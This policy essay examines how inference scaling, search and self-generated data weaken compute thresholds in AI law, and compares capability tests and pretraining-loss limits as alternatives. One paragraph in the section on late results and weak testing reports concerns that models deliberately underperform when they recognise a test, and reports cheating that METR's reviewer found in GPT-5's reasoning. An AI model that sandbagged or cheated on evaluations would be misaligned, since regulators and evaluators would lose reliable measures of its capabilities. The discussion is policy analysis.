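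In principle, this covers long search, but the Code doesn't fix an amount of inference compute, so much depends on which users the evaluator has in mind. An evaluator who spends $1,000 on each task could miss something that a well-funded group would find by spending $1 million. Running the same test at several budgets and extrapolating would partly address this. But if success needs one rare step, results that stay flat at small budgets give little warning of what a larger budget could achieve.

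None of this helps with models below the threshold, because nobody has to evaluate them. The natural response is to set the threshold lower to allow for enhancements. If regulators worried about models as capable as one pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, and enhancements could improve a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute, the threshold would have to be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler accepted that training compute would become a worse proxy if pretraining contributed less to a model's final capabilities. They expected this change to be gradual if it came, and suggested pairing compute with capability tests or user numbers as it happened.

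### Mending the count

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose keeping the threshold but adjusting it for techniques that save training compute. They wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force, so their proposals for the United States concern the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, which California, New York and Illinois now use. Pistillo was also the lead author of the Institute for Law and AI's article.

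| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | A detectable improvement takes about 14.4% more compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing an earlier model, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or more cautiously to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 |
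| Inference above the compute-optimal level | 100 to 1,000 times the inference replaces about 100 times the training compute; in maths and coding, 10^5 to 10^6 times replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times | Treat the threshold as crossed if the equivalent training compute would have crossed it |

The fine-tuning rule is meant to separate ordinary adaptation from retraining presented as fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos look for the smallest increase in compute that makes a detectable difference. Individual results in DeepMind's Chinchilla study scatter by about 1 per cent, so Pistillo and Villalobos require a 2 per cent fall in loss to be confident of an improvement. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, which they round up to 15 per cent extra. This figure depends heavily on the scaling law. On the older fit by Kaplan and colleagues,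 where ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, the same 2 per cent fall takes about 50 per cent more compute.

One of their examples doesn't follow from the rule. They say that a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would reach the American threshold, but adding 15 per cent would bring its compute only to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU and the states now count more fine-tuning than Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, at least when the original developer does it. If that developer spent 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP fine-tuning the example model, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 and the model would cross the EU's threshold. Under the 15 per cent rule, none of that fine-tuning would count. The rule is especially ill-suited to search, because a small amount of well-chosen data can change what a model does without changing its loss much. Pistillo and Villalobos note that one method, UL2R, can drastically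 improve performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. The round of self-generated data described in the first section added about 3 per cent, so it would not count either.

Pistillo and Villalobos's category of model reuse includes distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", trained agents teach a new one, which may end up better than its teachers. In one experiment, the student needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and eventually outperformed it by 42 per cent. "Reincarnation" uses earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 15 to match the old agent, or 2 to 5 to surpass it. Pistillo and Villalobos also worry that a developer could train a large teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the small student.

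Covering every student model of a large teacher model would deal with that case, if regulators knew about the teacher. New York's original law had a clause of this kind, which the legislature removed. The rule would not cover a model below the threshold that improves by training on its own filtered answers, because it has no large teacher. Dividing the threshold by ten could cover such a model, but only if "reuse" includes self-training. The figure of ten is also rough, since the savings in the cited studies range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50. So many developers now train on generated data that the lower threshold, 10^24 in the EU, could easily apply to almost everyone.

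Model expansion makes training more efficient without any search. The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, and the larger model learns faster because part of it already works. A lower threshold is a reasonable response to this gain, but the evidence for it comes from models far smaller than those the thresholds cover. The 76 per cent saving was for an image model, and the same technique saved 39 per cent on BERT-Base, an early language model. Whether developers would save as much at 10^25 FLOP is unknown. If they train the old and new parameters in separate stages, the EU would probably add together the compute used in each stage, but it doesn't adjust the total for the saving.

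The inference rule is the most relevant to search and the hardest to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, give its compute-optimal inference as about 10^11 FLOP per request, and suppose a developer uses 10^15 instead. They treat the excess as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which puts the model at 10^26 and over the EU's threshold. The step from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude, though they describe it as three.

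The baseline of 10^11 FLOP per request creates a bigger problem. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP trains a model with about 9 × 10^10 parameters, which uses about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a single token. The baseline therefore covers roughly one token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would exceed it by three orders of magnitude, so the rule would treat almost any chatbot built on such a model as having crossed the EU's threshold. A workable version would start from the compute used for one normal answer and count only the extra attempts or reasoning.

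Even then, somebody would have to decide whose inference compute counts. The same model might be below the threshold in a chatbot that uses little compute per answer and above it when a customer runs a thousand attempts per question. The provider can't know before training how much inference customers will run, and a cloud company can't verify it from the size of the training run. Regulators would therefore have to give up two of the properties that made training compute attractive in order to cover search.

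Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that evasion may be self-limiting, because using heavy inference to avoid regulation makes every interaction more expensive. This argument is persuasive for a product with millions of users, but less so for someone who needs one working cyberattack and pays for the search once. They also concede that enforcement would be difficult in mathematics and coding, where inference can replace so much training that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP.

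### Anthropic's proposal and the burden on small developers

Another fix is to lower the compute threshold and add a financial test so that the lower threshold doesn't cover small firms. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed this in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. The rules would cover developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

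Covered developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least every six months, they would publish a risk report on all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Each report would have to discuss material changes in capability since the last one, so the reports would cover some of what search adds after release. They would also cover a developer's smaller models, including one that had become much stronger through self-generated data.

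In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked its compute threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued on 30 November that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones.

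Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The framework's financial condition is therefore a fair test of Sacks's objection. Under that condition, a startup that earns $50 million and spends $200 million on research would not be covered even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. California's law would require the same startup to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, so Anthropic's scope is in this respect lighter for small developers than a law already in force. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) counts only five companies that meet both conditions today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

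Sacks has more of a point with the word "eventually". If the price trend that Heim and Koessler described has continued, 10^25 FLOP now costs around $3 million, which many software companies could pay. The compute condition would then exclude few serious developers, and coverage would depend almost entirely on the financial condition. A company whose $100 million in AI revenue doubled every year would pass $500 million in a little over two years. A business-software firm with $600 million in AI sales and one model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered, although its model might be far behind the frontier. Such firms still aren't most of Silicon Valley, and they can afford an evaluation, but the annual review would have to keep the threshold from gradually covering ordinary software companies.

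The draft bill has a weakness that matters more to the filter argument, which relies on good evaluations of models that cross the threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A model might cross the threshold and then get only a shallow test, without the long inference and good scaffolds that the filter's defenders count on.

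The hundredfold gap that Sacks complains about does have a use. If Pistillo and Villalobos are right about how much inference compute can substitute for training compute, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and given a few hundred times the usual inference could match a 10^27 FLOP model on some tasks, and a threshold set at the frontier would miss it. In mathematics and coding, they think inference can replace up to 10,000 times the training compute, which would make even a 10^25 FLOP threshold too high. The financial condition also reduces this margin, because it exempts a small company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and then uses it for extensive search, whatever the search finds.

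## The case that search defeats the threshold

Critics of training-compute thresholds think search removes the reason for having a threshold at all, while defenders think lower thresholds or better evaluations can deal with it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, February 2025) gives the most developed version of the critics' case, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, October 2025) revises it for the research organisation GovAI. In both versions, the effects depend on how the extra inference compute is used. Using it to answer users' requests after release could let a model below the threshold match one above it, while the effects of using it to train the next model are harder to predict.

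### More inference after release

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and users then run it with 10,000 times the normal inference compute. In Ord's example, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. This roughly follows his rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pretraining compute. Four tenfold increases then add 2.8 orders of magnitude, which takes 10^24 to about 6 × 10^26. The research he cites gives a range of 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

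If the rule held over that range, the search would be cheap. The previous section put a model of this size at 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a search using 10,000 times the compute of a normal 10,000-token answer would take 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about $13 at Heim and Koessler's price for training compute. Ord expects people to use such large multiples first on a small number of important tasks.

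He conceded that many search methods reach a plateau where more compute doesn't help. A model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, and getting past a plateau takes substantial research. But he thought companies were making quick progress, and gave the example of OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before answering). This is weak evidence about plateaus, because o3 and o1-mini are different models and some of o3's advantage may come from better training.

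Adding deployment compute to the training total could repair the threshold. But Ord argues that the present rules aim to regulate dangerous objects, whereas the new total would depend on how people use them. He suggests a compromise based on how a model was trained. The rules could cover all models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developers have trained them to benefit from long inference. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 at the end of 2024, so a regulator could have managed the lower threshold then. Ord concedes that this rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Now that reasoning training is common, the condition about long inference might also exclude very few models.

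Heavy inference has some advantages for regulators. If each task takes 100 times the compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies of a new model on the same chips, so the model's immediate impact is smaller. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give safety researchers time to study them. Stolen weights would also be less valuable, since the thief would still have to pay for the inference. But Ord adds in the October report that someone who needs only a few results, such as information for making a biological weapon, doesn't have to run the model at scale, and that inference scaling gives that person more models to choose from.

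### Inference used for training

In Ord's other scenario, a developer uses long inference to produce better training data. The simplest version adds filtered self-generated data, such as proofs or programs, to the next pretraining run. Ord doesn't think this changes much for regulators, because it mainly lets developers keep scaling pretraining when good human-written text runs short.

Repeating the cycle could have larger effects. His model for this is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It began with a randomly initialised network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. In each round, the network played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search program, which ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The network played better with search than without it. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search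 had favoured and the results of the games, and used the improved network to guide the next round of search.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without any search, the final network still scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so the weights now contained much of what the search had found.

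If the same cycle worked for language models, a company could improve them quickly without a much larger pretraining run. Ord doesn't claim it will work. The gains might stop after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model or years of engineering. In October he added that no laboratory was yet known to have succeeded at this with language models, which he took as a reason for caution.

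A compute threshold would work better in this scenario than for search after release. Ord writes that inference during training counts as training compute and would push the total over the EU's threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate private data does count, though the American state laws leave this unclear. Whether this compute would push a model over the threshold depends on the amount. The round of self-generated data in the first section raised the example model's total by only 3 per cent, but Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4, which alone is about the size of California's threshold.

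His main concern about this scenario is secrecy. He reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market, so a company could run many rounds internally before outsiders saw the results. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

Ord also softened his general criticism of thresholds in the October report. In February, he wrote that scaling inference after release would "derail" governance by training compute, but in October he wrote that it would "complicate" it. He no longer thought the problem necessarily meant abandoning thresholds, because large models benefit from search too and the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. He wants regulators to assume large inference budgets when they assess a model. He also notes that the EU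 could rely more on capability evaluations under its existing law, whereas California couldn't under SB 53. The report gives Ord's views, not GovAI's, so it isn't evidence that a second organisation reached the same conclusion.

Large models also benefit from search, but this only partly answers the objection. If a small model can help someone build a weapon when given enough search, it is dangerous even though a larger model can do more.

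### Rules written for the pretraining period

Nicholas Caputo, who belongs to the same Oxford institute as Ord, explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) why training compute had seemed a good thing to regulate. He argues that lawmakers wrote their rules while pretraining was the main source of progress, so regulators could watch the few companies that could afford it and leave everyone else alone.

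Caputo thought this period might be ending because good training data was running short. He uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the highest ability that pretraining alone can reach. If the leading companies got stuck there, others would catch up as chips became cheaper, and many firms would then try different ways to get past it. Regulators would have more companies to watch and less idea of where the next advance would come from.

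Caputo thinks thresholds would keep working if AI progress stalled, or if developers overcame the data shortage and pretraining again became the main source of progress. Training compute has continued to grow. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024, but by late 2026 David Sacks associated leading models with 10^27. These figures don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, so pretraining may have slowed as Caputo expected while total training compute kept rising. A threshold that counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning would be less outdated than one that counts only pretraining.

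Caputo first proposes more transparency from companies and more expert staff for regulators, who could offer small developers free or subsidised evaluations. He would consider special rules for sensitive data, such as data for biological research, but he thinks restricting the spread of algorithms would rarely be justified. He also considers counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report customers whose inference compute exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, unless those customers were trusted.

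He warns that this might fail because a dangerous search may not use an unusual amount of compute. The million-attempt search in the previous section supports his warning, since it used only 1/4,500 of the example model's training compute. A reporting threshold set above the training total would miss that search, but a large company using the model for customer service might eventually cross it.

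### Earlier objections from Hooker and Ball

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, Sara Hooker argued more broadly that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed number to work. Much of the evidence concerns better training, not search. For instance, the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Hooker also points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

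Hooker's discussion of search covers methods that use compute outside training, including picking the best of several answers, reasoning step by step and generating synthetic data. Hooker says these methods improve performance by a factor of 5 to 20. Heim and Koessler cite the same range, but as the increase in training compute that would have the same effect, which is a much weaker claim. Hooker also argues that risk often depends on the whole system, because agents that use tools or work with other agents can do things that the underlying model can't do alone. A FLOP count for one model doesn't measure these added abilities. Hooker recommends a combined risk index with a threshold that changes as models improve.

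Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, divides the case for thresholds into two assumptions: that compute determines capability, and that capability determines risk. Search is a reason to doubt only the first. The primer's main objection to the second is that risk also depends on where people use a model. The same language model may be harmless when used to search a historical archive and dangerous when used to summarise hospital patients' notes.

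Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects to thresholds on several grounds, only one of which concerns search. His post *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, raises a dilemma that Heim and Koessler also noted. Cheaper compute is a reason to raise a fixed threshold, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports the point about cheaper compute, with a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. On efficiency, Ball adds in another post, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that the threshold itself gives developers another reason to use less compute.

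One example of search is o1, which did better when it had more time to reason. Ball thought SB 1047 would probably not have covered o1-preview or o1-mini, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models. He acknowledged that nobody yet fully knew how far the approach would scale.

His other new objection is decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one training run over several data centres. If a developer divides 10^26 FLOP equally among four cloud companies, each supplies only 2.5 × 10^25, so none would have to report the developer under a rule that covers customers who use 10^26. But the model's training compute is still 10^26, and its developer has the same legal duties. Decentralised training therefore makes a threshold harder to enforce without making training compute a worse guide to ability. Ball thought the most extreme version, with training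 spread over people's home computers, was unlikely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

### The argument in steps

Most of what these critics say about search fits into one argument. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a reply to Ord, opposes it most directly. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper during a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under that ban, the threshold would determine which models may exist, so a mistake would matter much more than under current laws. The objections to each premise are in brackets.

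1. A compute threshold is useful only if it identifies most of the models that could be dangerous. (Heim and Koessler and Transformer deny this. For them, the threshold only has to choose models for testing better than the alternatives would.)
2. With enough search, a model below the threshold can match one far above it. (Ruiloba Portilla denies this for large gaps.)
3. The law leaves out most of the compute used in the search. (Ord himself denies this for search that goes into training. Transformer and Pistillo and Villalobos accept it for search after release, but suggest changing the count.)
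4. The abilities gained through search include dangerous ones. (Pistillo and Villalobos accept this in part, since they expect the gains to level off sooner outside mathematics and coding.)
5. People will get these abilities from models below the threshold before developers have found them in larger models. (Transformer denies this, because it expects new dangers to appear first in the models trained with the most compute.)

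*Conclusion:* The threshold no longer does its job, and lawmakers should replace it.

Someone could accept everything the critics say about search and still reject their conclusion by disputing the first premise. Transformer argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, likewise describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary", though it recommends that governments be able to replace the metric as well as the cutoff value. This is a good defence of having some threshold, but a weaker defence of basing it on training compute, because if most dangerous abilities came from search, testing only the largest models would save money but test the wrong models.

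### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree over the second premise, but they use almost the same rate of exchange between inference and training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference. This is equivalent to Ord's figure, in which one order of magnitude of inference replaces about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training. The reply's own example favours Ord even more. The model with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the other model reached with 111,300, which is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

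They disagree mainly about how far the exchange can continue. Ruiloba Portilla finds diminishing returns in every period, but did not study repeated sampling and filtering, the kind of search that benefits most from a verifier. At the exchange rates Pistillo and Villalobos propose, Ord's 10^24 model would usually match only a model of about 10^26, but in mathematics and coding it would match one of 10^27 or 10^28.

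Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that inference costs may be rising because models are completing longer tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. Only an increase relative to the human cost of the same task would show that developers are gaining capability by spending more on inference.

Another dispute is whether the law counts compute spent on search when the results are used to train the model's weights. The critics' argument is weakest where the search is large and the law counts all of it, as the EU mostly does. It is stronger where a law may count only the final round of training, or where a small amount of search produces a large gain. How often small searches do that for language models is an empirical question that Ord's example of AlphaGo Zero doesn't answer.

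It is also unclear whether populations of agents gain general or narrow abilities. Hooker's point that agents can do more than a single model doesn't show that a scaffold improved for one task will help with others. If the gains are narrow, regulators could focus on searches aimed at a few dangerous tasks, such as writing cyberattacks. If they are general, a better scaffold would have much the same effect as a better model, but the training-compute total wouldn't reflect the improvement.

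Finally, the two sides disagree about whether the thresholds have already missed important models. Ball gave the example of o1, and Ord suggested that OpenAI's deep research, a tool based on o3, might outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP while remaining below that threshold. Outsiders could only estimate how much compute was used to train these models. Both examples also concerned a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, might have covered the same models.

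## The case for triggers based on what a model can do

Regulators could also test the model instead of estimating its training compute. Under a capability trigger, legal duties begin once a model reaches a set result in tests, however it gained the ability. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way, because its legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and the compute total only creates a presumption that it does.

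OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law, goes further. OpenAI wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would also undergo periodic assessments by outside organisations that CAISI certifies. OpenAI doesn't say what the thresholds would be. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, proposes stricter rules. A model with dangerous capabilities would need adequate safeguards before public release, and evaluation would continue afterwards.

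### What the tests could measure

The most direct option is a test for a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into a set of test computers or guiding a beginner through a restricted laboratory procedure. The regulator learns from the result what the danger is and which safeguards might help. But somebody has to anticipate the danger and build a test for it before a model has the ability.

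A composite score measures general ability instead. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100 per cent, so Epoch puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. As Epoch AI explains, a model ranks higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as harder if capable models do badly on it. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

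- expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The number s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If s is 0.1 for two benchmarks, a model that scores 73 per cent on the first and 27 per cent on the second has a capability 10 points above the first's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second is 20 points harder. Epoch can then compare a model that was tested only on the first benchmark with one that was tested only on the second.

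Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, scores 150. Epoch plans to keep roughly to that scale as it adds benchmarks. A legislature that wrote an ECI score into law would have to either freeze one version, which newer models would eventually outgrow, or let a private organisation's updates move the threshold.

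One proposal already uses the index as a trigger. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, LessWrong user ptd (2026) wants companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles every 5 points, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model could finish, but admits that this is a heavy simplification.

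A trigger could also be based on task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times how long people take to do a range of tasks and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This measure is easier to explain to a legislator than an index, but METR needs tasks that the model can't do to find the upper limit, and those are running out. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so regulators could not have said with any confidence whether that model had crossed a legal trigger of 40 hours.

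Advocates of all these measures argue that they detect improvements from any source. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, makes no assumption about how capability grows with training compute. The index rose faster when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning around April 2024. Growth in METR's task length sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics.

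This is good evidence that capability scores reflect gains stored in the weights and any reasoning a model does in normal use. It doesn't show that they reflect gains from a search that a customer will run next year. To measure those, the testers would have to run a similar search themselves.

### How the test budget changes the result

A hypothetical law might cover any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hard programming tasks. Suppose a model's chance of success per attempt is 50 per cent on 20 of the tasks, 5 per cent on 40 and 0.1 per cent on the other 40. Suppose also that attempts are independent and a verifier recognises any correct answer. The costs assume the example model from the first section, 10,000 tokens per attempt and Heim and Koessler's price for training compute. The expected results are as follows.

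| Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Cost of the whole test | Does the law cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $0.14 | No |
| 10 | 36 | $1.40 | No |
| 100 | 64 | $14 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 85 | $140 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. A better scaffold could have a similar effect. If it raised the 5 per cent chance to 20 per cent, the model would solve 56 tasks with ten attempts each, and the law would cover it at that budget too. Real agents may use millions of tokens per attempt, which would make the test far more expensive.

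A legal trigger has to specify the number of attempts, reasoning setting, token limit, tools, scaffold and verifier as well as the score, because a score applies to a model at a particular setting. Epoch AI's index, for example, lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort and GPT-5 nano at high effort. Epoch AI keeps settings consistent in its own tests, but it also uses results from outside leaderboards and primary sources.

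Standard settings would make the trigger fair between companies, but users don't have to keep to them. A regulator could add a margin to allow for this, but the right margin differs between models. If the regulator can run only ten attempts per task, lowering the threshold from 50 solved tasks to 35 would catch the model in the table. But a second model might solve the same 36 tasks every time and never solve any of the others. It would also score 36 at ten attempts, and would still score 36 after a thousand. Testing at one attempt as well would tell the two apart, since the first model would score 12 and the second would still score 36.

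Capability triggers improve on training-compute thresholds for models whose gains are already in their weights. For search after release, people would have to agree on which search budget to test instead of which compute to count. This is still progress because testers can raise the budget.

### Late results, recognised tests and weak testing

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance but can't test the model until it exists. By the time results arrive, the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks. Forecasts of test scores could give some warning. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting agents' scores. Some predict scores directly from inputs such as compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability. But a forecast from training compute has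 the same weakness as a compute threshold. If a company starts using much more search than earlier developers did, the forecast will be too low.

Regular retesting deals with part of the delay. OpenAI's periodic assessments would cover highly capable models that a company uses only internally, and ARI's continued evaluation could detect improvements after release. Neither would help much if a new scaffold made a model dangerous the week after a test.

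A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. METR looked for this when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The reviewer also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. These checks are reliable only if the model's reasoning reflects what it is doing and the company answers honestly.

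Companies have a reason to get low scores. The developer of the model in the table could use ten attempts and a poor scaffold, truthfully report 36 solved tasks, and avoid being covered by the law. ARI therefore doesn't want developers to set the standards alone. It would have government testers check compliance at first, then let approved private testers take over once there are enough of them.

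Independent testers still need time and money. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even if CAISI was short of staff or hardware. Long searches would be among the first tests to be cut back, since they need the most staff and hardware. Testers would also have to decide which models to examine. Public benchmark results can help with models that anyone can download or rent, but not with a model that has only been used inside the company.

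### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Measuring pretraining loss doesn't require choosing a test budget. A developer runs a model through a fixed text once and records how well it predicts each token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, does the same for the other tokens in the text, and averages the results. This average is the loss, also known as log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means that it was about 47 per cent.

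On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this measure to set the pace of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures as a first step and suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

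*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

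Loss has an advantage over compute as a trigger because it accounts for gains in training efficiency. If a better algorithm lets a company reach the same loss with half the compute, a compute threshold treats the new model as smaller, while a loss limit treats the two as equal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point, arguing that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A loss limit would deal with training efficiency much better than with search.

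OpenAI's own figures show how much a training-compute threshold can miss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the change to reasoning models. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period, and Toby Ord suspects that the loss curve's shape may partly come from how OpenAI measured it. But such an error would have to be large to hide three years of improvement in pretraining.

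### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Loss falls over time in both companies' curves, but readers can compare only their shapes, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

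Two models that predict a passage equally well can have very different losses per token if they divide it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose both assign the passage the same overall probability, with a total negative logarithm of 200. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 200 has a loss of 1.00. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside organisation could fairly easily build one data set for measuring every leading company's models.

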